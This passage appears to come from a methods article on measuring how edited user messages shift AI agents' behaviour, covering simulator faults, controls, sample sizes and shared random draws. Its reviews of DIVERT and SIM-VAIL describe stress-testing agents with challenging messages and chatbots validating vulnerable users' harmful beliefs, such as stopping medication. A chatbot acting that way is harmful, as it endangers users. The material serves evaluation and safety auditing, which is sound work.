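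They tried ten faults on four existing sets of tests. The best two sets caught six, another caught five, and the last caught none. Three of the faults are especially relevant to edited branches:

| Fault | How they introduced it | Existing sets that caught it | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one agent | Told the simulator to excuse that agent's errors and praise its work | 0 of 4 | 53% |
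| Carrying over dissatisfaction | Recorded annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait | 3 of 4 | 51% |
| Stopping early | Cut the conversation to about half the real user's number of turns | 1 of 4 | 51% |

The human raters saw a normal and a faulty conversation and had to pick the faulty one, so guessing would give 50%. These figures show that reading a few conversations is a poor safeguard against such faults, but they don't measure how often the faults arise on their own.

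A simulator that favours one agent does the most damage when an evaluator compares two agents. If the simulated customer tolerates the first agent's mistakes but not the second's, the first may look less sensitive to impatience than it is. Carried-over dissatisfaction is a form of look-ahead bias. The customer in the unedited branches is no longer content, so those branches no longer work as a control. Early stopping hides consequences that take several turns to appear. This problem is worse if impatience makes the simulator quit sooner, as dissatisfied customers can in *τ-Emotion-Bench*.

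Zhou and colleagues also built their own set of tests, which caught all ten faults. They chose both the faults and the tests, which makes this result less impressive. Their measures of overall user behaviour missed one of the faults, early stopping, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did, and cutting its conversations short made them look more realistic. A separate check on whether the simulated user kept to the original requirements caught it, but only narrowly.

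Simulated users also made some errors that nobody had deliberately introduced. One asked two agents for a logo and a banner and called both results "perfect", although one agent delivered image files and the other supplied only prompts for making the images elsewhere. Another simulator wrote code in its messages at 3.46 times the rate of real users, often doing the agent's debugging for it. A third dropped the user's demand for an 8K image and approved a much smaller one. In the booking example, a simulator like these might accept the 15:30 or point out the agent's mistake more precisely than a real customer would.

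On 351 real sessions, none of six simulators came first on all three of the paper's main measures. The simulator from τ²-bench scored 82 out of 100 for resembling real users as a group, but only 33 for reproducing the ranking of nine agents based on real users' reactions. The scores may not carry over to airline bookings, which are quite different from those sessions, but they are still a good reason not to choose a simulator just because its messages seem natural.

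### Showing the simulator what the user would see

Real users respond to what an agent does as well as to what it writes. Lv and colleagues studied 16,000 sessions. Those with more than one user message averaged 99.3 tool calls, and users reacted to files, command outputs and partial results. Among the corrections that the researchers could classify, the most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of something said earlier, with about 7,000 cases, compared with 2,100 about the agent's approach and 1,900 about format.

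Of the corrections, 36.0% came straight after tool use, but we can't say that tool use prompts corrections without knowing how often other user messages came straight after it. The counts are also rough because they come from keyword matching, and a word such as "again" was enough to count as a complaint about lost context.

A simulator that reads only the agent's messages will miss some of what a customer would notice. Suppose the agent moves the booking before the customer agrees and doesn't mention it. A real customer might receive a confirmation e-mail and object. The evaluator should show the simulator that e-mail, but not the airline's internal database, which no customer could see. A simulator may still miss a problem when it has the evidence. The simulated user who approved the image prompts had information about the agent's workspace, which contained no images.

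### Which design to use

The evaluator should choose the simplest design that reaches the behaviour being measured. If that behaviour comes before the user's next message, the run can end before that message. If it comes later and the user's recorded messages still make sense in every branch, the evaluator can replay them. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a simulated user whose traits and rules for reacting are fixed in advance.

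Before relying on replay, the evaluator should have a person or a judge check that each recorded message fits the agent's latest reply. If some don't, it is better to run both sets again with a simulator than to drop those branches, because they are often the ones in which the edit changed the agent's behaviour most. Every simulated branch also contains the agent's next reply, so the evaluator can report the immediate effect alongside the final outcome without extra runs.

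Researchers should check a result that depends on a simulator with a second simulator, run from the same snapshots with the same edits. Chen and colleagues tried three different language models inside BRIDGE on 100 scenarios, and no agent's pass rate changed by more than 4 points. But 4 points is close to the 4.8-point drop that Yang and colleagues found for impatient and hostile users. The rules for choosing the user's actions also stayed the same, so this was a fairly easy test. The two simulators should therefore differ in those rules as well as in the underlying model.

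The evaluator should compare the shifts, since two simulators can produce different success rates but still show the same effect from the edit. If one gives a shift of 15 points and the other 5, as in the booking example, the evaluator should report both and read the conversations where they diverge. In that example, the conversations would readily show that one simulated customer keeps accepting the 15:30. If both simulators were equally agreeable, they would produce the same wrong shift, and only a comparison with real customers would reveal the error.

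## Measuring the shift against the agent's ordinary variation

Once the branches have finished, the evaluator has two sets of results from the same prefix. The behavioural shift is the difference between their averages:

shift = (Y′₁ + … + Y′ₖ) ÷ K − (Y₁ + … + Yₖ) ÷ K

Each Y′ is the result of an edited branch, each Y is the result of an unedited one, and K is the number of branches in each set. If the result is yes or no, Y is 1 or 0 and the averages are rates. In the first booking example, with 20 branches in each set, the rates were 45% and 10%, a shift of 35 percentage points.

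This is an estimate, because another 20 branches of each kind would give a somewhat different number. How far off it might be depends on how much the agent varies when nothing has changed.

### Why the recorded run is the wrong baseline

Evaluators should compare the edited branches with unedited branches rather than with the recorded run. The recorded run is only one of the many ways the original conversation could have gone, and it may be atypical, since evaluators often pick a run because it failed.

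Suppose the agent failed to move the customer's flight in the recorded run. The evaluator rewrites turn 3 and runs 20 branches with the new message and 20 with the original. The agent succeeds in 10 of the edited branches and 8 of the original ones, so the estimated effect of the rewrite is 10 percentage points. Comparing the edited branches with only the recorded run would show a gain of 50 points, 40 of which come from running the agent again. If the recorded run had succeeded, the same comparison would show a loss of 50 points.

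The choice of runs can greatly change the measured effect. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and compared the new final answer with the recorded one. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 recorded failures (50.9%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 recorded successes (14.7%) became failures. Counting only the recorded failures would give a gain of 51 percentage points, but the net gain over all 1,924 conversations was 108 successes, or 5.6 points.

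Li and colleagues' other experiment, Turn Surgery, replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The average gain over the recorded runs was 0.148 (95% interval 0.116 to 0.180). For 40 selected conversations, they instead compared each edited continuation with a fresh unedited one, and the average gain was 0.0847 (0.027 to 0.154).

The two averages come from different sets of conversations, so we can't subtract one from the other to find out how much of the gain was luck. The larger sample covers five models and six types of task, while the smaller one covers one model and five types. The second interval also includes 0.148. A fair test would compare both baselines on the same 40 conversations.

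The control also lets us detect replacements that hurt. Pass-or-fail conversations entered the larger sample only if the recorded run had failed, so no replacement in them could do worse than that run. Compared with fresh unedited continuations, 57 of 219 replacements helped and 35 hurt.

Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature 0. At that setting, only 71.7% of the largest effects that Li and colleagues re-ran stayed in the same class over three runs.

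Canale and Soulis use a similar control, a "paired placebo". At the step where another model proposed a correction, they continue the run five times from the correction and five times from the agent's own original action, then subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps of failed runs, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

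### How many branches a single prefix needs

The 10-point effect in the example above is very uncertain. For two independent rates, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = √0.0245 ≈ 0.157

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 31 points, in each direction. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −21 to +41 points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the rewrite helps. The interval for the 35-point shift in the first example runs from about 10 to 60 points, which is decent evidence that impatience matters but a poor estimate of how much.

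This formula is unreliable when a rate is near 0 or 100%. If the agent never lapsed in 20 unedited branches, the formula gives that rate a standard error of zero, as if lapses were impossible. Shah avoids this problem by using Wilson intervals for rates. For 0 lapses in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%.

Before running anything, the evaluator can calculate how many branches would be enough. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the number in each arm (the edited or the unedited set) is

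(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The effect is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of branches:

| True success rate, unedited → edited | Effect | Branches per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 70% | 30 points | 40 |
| 40% → 60% | 20 points | 95 |
| 40% → 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 40% → 45% | 5 points | 1,531 |

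A few dozen branches would therefore be far too few to measure an effect as small as the 4.8-point drop that Yang and colleagues found for impatient and hostile users.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing whole agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of an entire benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the experiment behind those figures, which ran six configurations ten times each on 500 coding tasks. It reports that repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Branches from a shared prefix can't diverge before the edit point, so this early variation doesn't affect the comparison between them.

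With few branches per prefix, measured effects may be indistinguishable from chance. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to find the files in a code repository that needed changing. The researchers continued eight times from each of 190 points, which took 12.7 hours in total, and estimated how much individual steps changed the result. Only 5.3% of the 190 effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none survived a correction for the number of tests.

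They conclude that the variation comes mostly from the task, not the step, so more replays alone probably wouldn't fix the problem. That may be right, but eight branches could have missed substantial effects. For a pass-or-fail outcome, eight branches per arm can reliably detect only a change as large as a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 80%.

### Pooling many conversations

Running 385 branches from one prefix would give a precise answer about only one moment in one conversation. To learn about impatient customers in general, the evaluator should calculate the shift in each of many conversations and average the shifts.

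Suppose the true shift varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the success rates are about 40% and 50% as before. With n conversations and K branches per arm in each, the standard error of the average shift is roughly

√((0.2² + 0.49 ÷ K) ÷ n)

The 0.49 is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, the variation from branch to branch. Here are four ways to spend 400 branches per arm:

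| Conversations | Branches per arm in each | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20.3 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 3.6 points |

Extra branches reduce only the second term under the square root, while extra conversations reduce both. With 100 conversations, 6 branches per arm would be enough to detect an average shift of 10 points with 80% power.

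One branch per arm is in theory the most efficient choice, but it doesn't show which conversations are sensitive. It also requires 400 rewrites, and someone has to check that each one leaves the task unchanged. An intermediate design is a sensible compromise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe such an experiment, which tested the effect of replacing part of an agent's history with a summary. It continued the agent's run from 590 points, with three to five samples in each arm.

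The evaluator should calculate the interval for the average shift by resampling whole conversations. This means drawing conversations at random from the set, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and including all the branches of each conversation drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the average shift, repeats the whole process 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues calculated their Turn Surgery intervals this way.

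Resampling individual branches instead would treat 20 branches from one conversation as if they came from 20 different customers. In the design with 20 conversations and 20 branches per arm, this would give a standard error of about 3.5 points rather than the correct 5.7.

If several recorded runs come from the same benchmark task, the evaluator should resample tasks. He et al. found that the task explained 64% of the differences in how much an agent's results varied between replays, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Forty conversations drawn from four tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would behave on a fifth task.

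### What to count as the result

The formula works for anything an evaluator can turn into a number. The same branches can show a large shift on one measure and none on another, so the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | In the booking example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The customer ends up on the 9:10 with a $40 charge | Misses any change that leaves the ending the same |
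| Tool calls and their inputs | The agent changes the booking before the customer says yes | Also picks up harmless detours |
| Judge score | How clearly the agent states the price, from 1 to 5 | The judge adds noise and biases of its own |
| Change of answer | The agent recommends a different flight | Needs an answer that software can extract |
| Similarity of the remaining conversation | How closely the later messages match in meaning | Doesn't show whether a difference matters |

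Task success is the easiest measure to defend, but it is coarse. In the file-finding tasks of He and colleagues, an intervention could change a pass-or-fail score in 73.2% of tasks. When the score was the share of the correct files that the agent found, an intervention could change it in 98.6% of tasks. A booking task could also give partial credit, for example when the agent chooses the right flight but charges the wrong amount.

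Tool calls show the agent's behaviour more directly. The simplest approach is to name one call in advance and count how often it happens. To compare everything the agent might do next, the evaluator can add up the differences between the two sets of rates, ignoring signs, and halve the total. Statisticians call the result the total variation distance. Suppose the agent's first action after turn 3 is as follows:

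| First action after turn 3 | Unedited branches | Edited branches |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the customer to confirm | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Changes the booking | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Searches again | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The differences are 35, 35 and 0 points, so the distance is 35 points. Unlike a difference between rates, the distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Two sets of 20 unedited branches from this agent would typically be about 12 points apart. To allow for this, the evaluator can shuffle the labels "edited" and "unedited" among the 40 branches many times, recalculate the distance each time, and see how often the distance reaches 35 points.

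Judges are useful for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear. Shah warns that they add noise and prefers rules for any result that people need to trust. What a judge reads can also bias it. Shah and colleagues asked a judge which step of a run was to blame, first hiding the later steps and then showing them. Showing the later steps moved the judge's choice towards the end by an average of 54% of the run's length. A judge that scores the agent's reply to turn 3 should therefore not see how the conversation ended.

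Even with the labels hidden, the judge can tell which branches were edited if it sees the impatient message. The evaluator could show it the original message in both sets, but then an apology for the delay would look strange. It may be better to show the judge only the part of the reply being assessed, such as the sentence that states the price.

Similarity also needs a baseline. Suppose the later messages in edited branches have an average similarity of 0.76 to those in unedited branches. To interpret that figure, the evaluator also needs to compare unedited branches with one another, and edited branches with one another. If those averages are 0.82 and 0.80, their mean is 0.81, and the relevant difference is 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05.

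An evaluator who tries all five measures and reports the one with the largest shift will often find an apparent effect by chance. If the measures were independent and the edit had no effect, at least one would still be significant at the 5% level 23% of the time. The evaluator should name the main measure before running the branches.

### The normalised drop

A fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 30% to 20% are different in points, but in both cases the agent has lost a third of its original rate. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, use a measure that treats them alike. They ran a reasoning model ten times on a prompt and ten times on each version with one part removed, then calculated

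clip((c_orig − c_edit) ÷ c_orig, 0, 1)

c_orig is the share of original runs that gave the model's usual answer, and c_edit is the share of edited runs that gave that same answer. "Clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. If the usual answer appears in 9 of 10 original runs and 6 of 10 edited runs, the score is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33. If it never appears in the edited runs, the score is 1.

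Two runs count as the same if their extracted answers match, even if the rest of the text differs. Levy and colleagues also dropped any prompt whose usual answer appeared in fewer than 70% of the original runs. This is sensible because there is little point in testing whether an edit changed an answer that the model does not reliably repeat.

When used to test an agent, the measure misses any edit that makes the usual answer more common, and it makes noise look like sensitivity. Suppose the usual answer has an 80% chance of appearing in each run, edited or not. With ten original and ten edited runs, the unclipped score would average close to zero, but clipping sets negative scores to zero, which raises the average to about 0.08. The 70% rule raises it further, to about 0.09, because it selects for prompts whose original runs happened to agree.

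Levy and colleagues wanted labels between 0 and 1 for training a second model to predict sensitivity from a single run, and the formula suits that purpose. An evaluator who wants an average shift should leave out the clipping and report the two rates along with the ratio.

### Same run, same random draws

Everything so far compares averages, but a customer might ask about a single run, "If I had been polite, would the agent have charged me without asking?" This is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it concerns the same run with the same random draws and only the customer's politeness changed.

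Suppose the model picks its next action with a single random draw. The software lays the options along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option that covers that number. After the polite message, "ask for confirmation" covers 0 to 0.90 and "change the booking" covers the rest. After the impatient message, the boundary moves to 0.55.

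| Random number | After the polite message | After the impatient message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.70 | Asks | Changes the booking |
| 0.95 | Changes the booking | Changes the booking |

If the customer was impatient and the draw was 0.70, a polite message would have changed what the agent did. With a draw of 0.95, the agent would have gone ahead even if the customer had been polite. The average effect over all draws is 35 points, the same as with fresh draws in every branch.

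Sharing the draws also reduces noise. In this example, the difference between paired branches has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, compared with 0.34 for independent branches, so the evaluator needs about a third fewer pairs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing draws between different models reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% on benchmark datasets. But when people compared the models' answers in pairs, shared and independent draws could produce different rankings, even with unlimited data.

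### When an exact zero is misleading

Mahale compares fresh and shared draws on an invented chain of four steps. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 at random. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps, one before the retrieval and one after it, do not affect the outcome. In the recorded run, both values are 1, so the outcome is 1.

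With fresh draws, redoing the unconnected first step appears to lower the outcome by 0.5, the same amount as redoing the retrieval. This is because every later step, including the retrieval, also runs again, and Mahale measures the effect against the recorded outcome. If the evaluator instead subtracted the average outcome of an unedited control, meaning fresh runs that kept the original step, the effect would be 0 for the first step and −0.45 for the retrieval.

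Shared draws also give exactly 0 for the unconnected steps, but they can give 0 for the retrieval too. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. Changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 then changes the tool call from 0 to 1, and the average stays at 0.5. The retrieval affected both halves of the outcome, but the effects cancelled exactly, so more runs wouldn't help.

Similarly, an impatient message in the booking might make the agent skip the fare rules, which makes an error more likely, but also choose a simpler flight change, which makes an error less likely. These effects could cancel out, so an evaluator who finds no effect on the outcome should check whether the steps changed before concluding that the agent ignored the message.

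### Why sharing draws is hard in practice

A real model samples each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Laying all the tokens' probabilities along one line works badly, because a small change in the probability of a token near the start of the line moves the boundaries of all the later ones. Mahale calculated how often two branches would pick the same token when the total variation distance between their probabilities was 18 percentage points. With the best possible method, they agree 82% of the time. With one shared random number, agreement ranged from 0.4% to 63%, depending on the size of the vocabulary and how evenly the probabilities were spread. These figures come from artificial probabilities, not from a language model.

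The best method needs the original branch's probabilities at every token, which takes one extra pass through the model per step. Another option is to give each token in the vocabulary its own random number:

next token = argmaxᵥ (log Pᵥ + Uᵥ)

Each token v has a probability Pᵥ and a random number Uᵥ drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The sampler picks the token with the highest log Pᵥ + Uᵥ. Each token is then chosen with probability Pᵥ, and changing one token's probability no longer shifts the others along a line.

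No method keeps two conversations aligned for long once they have diverged. If the agent is quoting a price in one branch and apologising in the other, the same random numbers apply to unrelated choices. The evaluator also needs a model that accepts supplied random numbers and otherwise runs reproducibly, despite rounding differences on busy servers. Mahale recommends first replaying unchanged runs to measure how often they differ, and not reporting any effect smaller than that rate.

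Fresh draws with an unedited control are simpler than shared draws and better suited to measuring how much an agent depends on its users' manner. Shared draws are worth the extra work when someone needs to know about one particular run.

### Inferring the draws and giving a guaranteed set

Sometimes part of the randomness lies outside the model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station from an operator's request in ordinary language. The network then returns measurements of speed and delay, which the agent summarises in a report. The operator wants to know what the report would have contained after a different request.

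The agent's random draws are recorded, but the network's exact radio conditions and bursts of traffic are not. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore train a neural network on simulated runs to infer likely conditions from the agent's actions and the measurements. They replay the agent with the new request and its original draws, then run the simulator under the inferred conditions.

The test used an emulated network, which could be re-run with the same random seed to find the true answer. In each of 100 test cases, a judge picked the report that best matched the true one. It picked the report based on inferred conditions 92 times and the report from a fresh run of the emulated network 8 times. The report from a fresh run in the simulator was never chosen. Although the emulated network was more accurate than the simulator, its fresh run usually lost because the traffic and radio conditions differed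 from those in the original run.

A single predicted report can still be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also use conformal prediction to produce a set of reports. The software generates candidates one at a time. It keeps each candidate that has a high enough quality score and isn't too similar to those already kept, and it stops when the best score passes a third threshold.

The guarantee comes from choosing those thresholds on cases with known answers. Suppose the operator will tolerate a miss, meaning a set with no acceptable report, 10% of the time, and there are 150 calibration cases. If the true miss rate were 10%, we would expect about 15 misses and see 7 or fewer only 1.4% of the time. Thresholds that produce just 7 misses are therefore probably safe. Because the software tries many combinations of thresholds, it applies a stricter test to each. With high probability, the thresholds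 it accepts keep the miss rate within the limit.

The guarantee holds on average over requests like those used in calibration. It doesn't mean that any particular set has a 90% chance of being right, and it may not hold for a new kind of request. A large and varied set is still a sign to the operator that the original run doesn't settle the question.

The test edits also differ from making turn 3 impatient. They change what the operator asks for, such as the number of connected devices or the length of the test, and each episode has only one request. In a simulated booking, the evaluator controls the database and any random tool failures, so doesn't need to infer them. The method would be relevant for a recorded conversation with a real airline, where nobody can restore the original seat availability and prices.

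## What three studies found when they changed user messages

Three studies from 2026, on customer service, mental-health conversations and board-game coaching, changed a user message partway through a conversation and let a language model continue. All three report that the new messages made a difference, in some cases a very large one. But none changed only the user's manner, as the impatient turn 3 does, so they are weak evidence of how an agent treats a curt customer.

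### DIVERT in customer service

Nakash and colleagues tested DIVERT on 278 tasks from the τ-bench family: 50 about an airline, 114 about a shop and 114 about a phone company. The agents were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers measured how efficiently a method finds failures by counting failed runs per 100,000 tokens that the agent writes. They also counted the different tasks on which the agent fails at least once.

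The DIVERT study added the method's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes, with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and 12 runs per task throughout.

| Runs per task | Customer's message at the branch | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Failing tasks (average per domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | No branch | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches | An ordinary new message | 15.1 | 75 |
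| 8 full runs, 4 branches | A message written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches | The least similar of three such messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching with an ordinary message is the study's closest match to an unedited control. At the chosen turn, the simulator writes its next message as usual, without being told to make things harder for the agent. This isn't a true control because the wording still differs from the recorded message, but it shows the effect of branching without a deliberate edit.

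Most of the gain in efficiency came from branching with an ordinary message, which accounted for 1.5 (58%) of the 2.6 rise in the failure rate. Reusing the start of each conversation is enough to explain this part of the rise. If the agent writes 30% fewer tokens in a branch than in a full run, 8 full runs and 4 branches use as many tokens as 10.8 full runs. The rate then rises from 13.6 to 13.6 × 12 ÷ 10.8, or 15.1, with the same number of failures. Nakash and colleagues measured a saving of about 20% on airline tasks, and branches in the other two domains reuse more of the conversation.

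Branching with an ordinary message lowered the number of failing tasks by 3 per domain, probably because branches that share a beginning give the agent fewer separate chances to go wrong. Using challenging messages then raised the number by 5, and picking the least similar one raised it by 1 more. Overall, about 9 more of the 278 tasks failed than with full runs, and the edits account for all of that increase.

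### How much the edits themselves did

Nakash and colleagues set out to find failures, so they don't report how much more often the agent fails after an edit, but we can estimate this roughly from the table. If the agent wrote as many tokens after the least similar messages as after ordinary ones, the total number of failures rose by about 7%, because the failure rate rose from 15.1 to 16.2. Only a third of the runs were branches, so if all runs would otherwise have failed equally often, the edited branches failed about 22% more often than the ordinary ones.

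The airline results suggest a smaller effect. An appendix gives the agent's tokens and failure rate for many mixtures of full runs and branches, and multiplying the two gives the number of failed runs. Here are the mixtures with five runs per task, again with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Full runs + branches per task | Agent tokens | Failed runs per 100,000 tokens | Failed runs, out of 250 | Failing tasks, out of 50 |
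|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 0 | 903,000 | 15.5 | 140 | 40 |
| 4 + 1 | 878,000 | 16.6 | 146 | 41 |
| 3 + 2 | 816,000 | 18.0 | 147 | 41 |
| 2 + 3 | 846,000 | 18.2 | 154 | 41 |
| 1 + 4 | 752,000 | 19.0 | 143 | 42 |

From the top row to the bottom row, failures per token rise by 23%, but the number of failed runs rises by only 2%. If edited branches had failed 22% more often, the bottom row would show about 165 failures instead of 143. The largest gap in the table, between 140 and 154 failures, is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. On the airline tasks, then, DIVERT found more failures per token mainly because its runs were shorter.

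The number of failing tasks depends on the model too. With eight runs per task, replacing four of the full runs with branches had these effects on the airline tasks:

| Agent | Failing tasks, 8 full runs | Failing tasks, 4 full runs and 4 branches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45 | 43 |

DIVERT did best with Gemini on the 114 retail tasks, where the number Gemini failed at least once rose from 75 to 87. Llama failed at least once on 109 of the retail tasks with or without DIVERT, so editing a message could reveal few additional tasks where it fails. Nakash and colleagues report that DIVERT did no worse than full runs in any domain, but that is because they add branches to a fixed number of full runs, which also increases the total number of runs.

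The study used a single random seed and gives no error bars. An appendix refers to a comparison with branches from a fixed position, but the ablation has no such condition, so we don't know whether letting the model choose the turn helped. The tables also appear to contain errors. Llama's failure rates are ten times too high for the tokens listed, and seem to be failures per million tokens. Two tables list the same nine counts of failing tasks, even though GPT-OSS and Gemini swap the roles of agent and customer between them. Different agents are unlikely to match in all nine settings, so one column is probably a copy of the other. This matters because the two tables are the paper's evidence that the results don't depend on which model plays the customer.

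DIVERT's edits mix changes of wording with changes of content, such as the invented insurance number, so its totals don't show the effect of an impatient message. Developers can still use the failures to find conversations to read and fix, after discarding those in which the customer's task changed.

### SIM-VAIL in mental-health conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of one message. Its system, SIM-VAIL, tests chatbots with simulated users who have a mental-health problem. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a conversation in which the chatbot's supportive replies strengthen the belief or habit that is harming the user.

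One study combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as getting permission for a risky action, to create 30 simulated users. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and draw out unsafe replies. It also scored each chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores tended to rise as the conversations went on.

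According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues added the test of rewritten messages after a reviewer objected that rising scores don't prove there is a loop, since a chatbot might get worse over a conversation no matter what the user said. The reviewer suggested changing a message to find out.

In each conversation, the researchers looked for the first reply that scored at least 7 and was followed by another exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the user message just before that reply to put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then answered both the original message and the rewritten one, with everything earlier in the conversation unchanged, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the two new replies. The new reply to the original message served as the control.

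The rewritten messages led to much lower scores, with a paired t of −38.29. A paired t is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard error. Weilnhammer and colleagues plot the average difference rather than stating it in the text, but we can express it in standard deviations by dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs:

38.29 ÷ √482 ≈ 1.74

The average fall was therefore about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies, which is a very large effect by ordinary standards. If that standard deviation were 2 points, for example, the scores would have fallen by about 3.5 points on average.

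The count of 482 conversations comes from the figure's caption. The methods section gives 518, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the rewrite had made no difference in any of the other 36, including them would reduce the average fall by only 7%.

### Less pressure or a different request

A different message at the same point produced a much safer reply, so these chatbots don't simply get worse regardless of the user. This answers the reviewer's objection well, but it is harder to say what in the message the chatbots responded to.

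The instructions required the rewrite to keep the user's voice, vocabulary and style, but to show more doubt about the harmful belief, more willingness to slow down and more openness to professional help. These changes alter what the user thinks and wants. Suppose a user in a manic phase writes, "I've stopped my medication and I've never thought so clearly. I'm right, aren't I?" The rewrite might be, "I've stopped my medication and I feel clear, but maybe I should ask my doctor?" A chatbot that answered "Yes, you're right" both times would score terribly on the first reply and well on the second, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

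Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from the user saying less that would be harmful to agree with. That still fits the idea of a loop in which the chatbot follows the user's lead, but it doesn't show that a calmer tone makes a chatbot more careful. To test that, the rewrite would have to keep the user just as determined to stop the medication and change only how hard they press for approval.

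A related problem is that Opus scored the replies with the preceding conversation in its input, including the rewritten message, which showed when the user had become more open to help. This is hard to avoid, because whether a reply like "Yes, you're right" is dangerous depends on what the user said. Claude models also wrote the user messages and the rewrites and scored the replies, so the messages and scores may reflect the same idea of what a safe conversation sounds like.

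There is some evidence that the scores are reasonable. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges from the original conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, so the model's ratings matched a doctor's about as well as another doctor's did, though neither correlation is high. The doctors didn't rate the replies to rewritten messages, which were scored by a different Claude model.

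The result also describes only messages just before a serious lapse, in conversations designed to make the chatbot behave badly. The effect at an ordinary point could be much smaller, since a reply that already scores 1 can't improve. Safer models also have few such lapses to test. Only 2 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations as a chatbot qualified, so Weilnhammer and colleagues left that model out.

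### How long the effect of one message lasts

The test of user messages stops at the next reply. In a companion test, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the chatbot's own harmful reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue for five more exchanges, with the simulated user free to respond. Compared with the unchanged branch, the concern scores were lower by this much:

| Chatbot reply after the replaced one | Difference in points |
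|---|---|
| 1st | −0.68 |
| 2nd | −0.74 |
| 3rd | −0.66 |
| 4th | −0.63 |
| 5th | −0.42 |

The difference seems to shrink by the fifth reply, but the trend isn't statistically significant. This is evidence that one changed message can affect a conversation for some time. It doesn't show how long a changed user message would matter, because the test changed the chatbot's side of the history.

The simulated users in these branches had instructions to keep steering towards an unsafe reply. They pushed slightly less after a safer one, by 0.12 points, but Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. A real person might have calmed down more, which could have made the improvement last longer, or might have left for a more agreeable chatbot.

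### Questions from players in a board-game study

In their Othello experiment, Siyan and colleagues used messages from real players. They gave their chat assistant, GPT-5.5, a picture of the board and the best next move. They told it to help players reason for themselves, but it could give the answer when players asked.

Siyan and colleagues first tried simulating the players as well. Language models with invented personalities held 270 conversations with the assistant. Some patterns matched those of real players, but others were reversed. The odds that the assistant named the best move were less than half as high when real players explained their thinking, but more than twice as high when simulated players did. The researchers therefore went back to the real messages and had GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite them one at a time, leaving the earlier conversation and the board unchanged. The reversed patterns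 are a good reason to prefer real messages where they exist.

They made two kinds of edit. The first changed a question about the next move into one about the move just played, so "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?" The second changed a suggestion into an open request, so "i dont see much better. a7?" became "i dont see much better. what do you recommend?" They also made each kind of edit in reverse. The assistant answered both the original and the rewritten message, and three language models labelled what each reply contained.

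| Edit | What they looked for in the reply | Original message | Rewritten message | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move → move just played | A report on the board | 16% | 94% | 32 |
| Suggested move → open request | The best move | 46% | 94% | 149 |
| Open request → suggested move | The best move | 94% | 74% | 132 |

Only three messages were available for turning a question about the last move into one about the next, which was too few to test.

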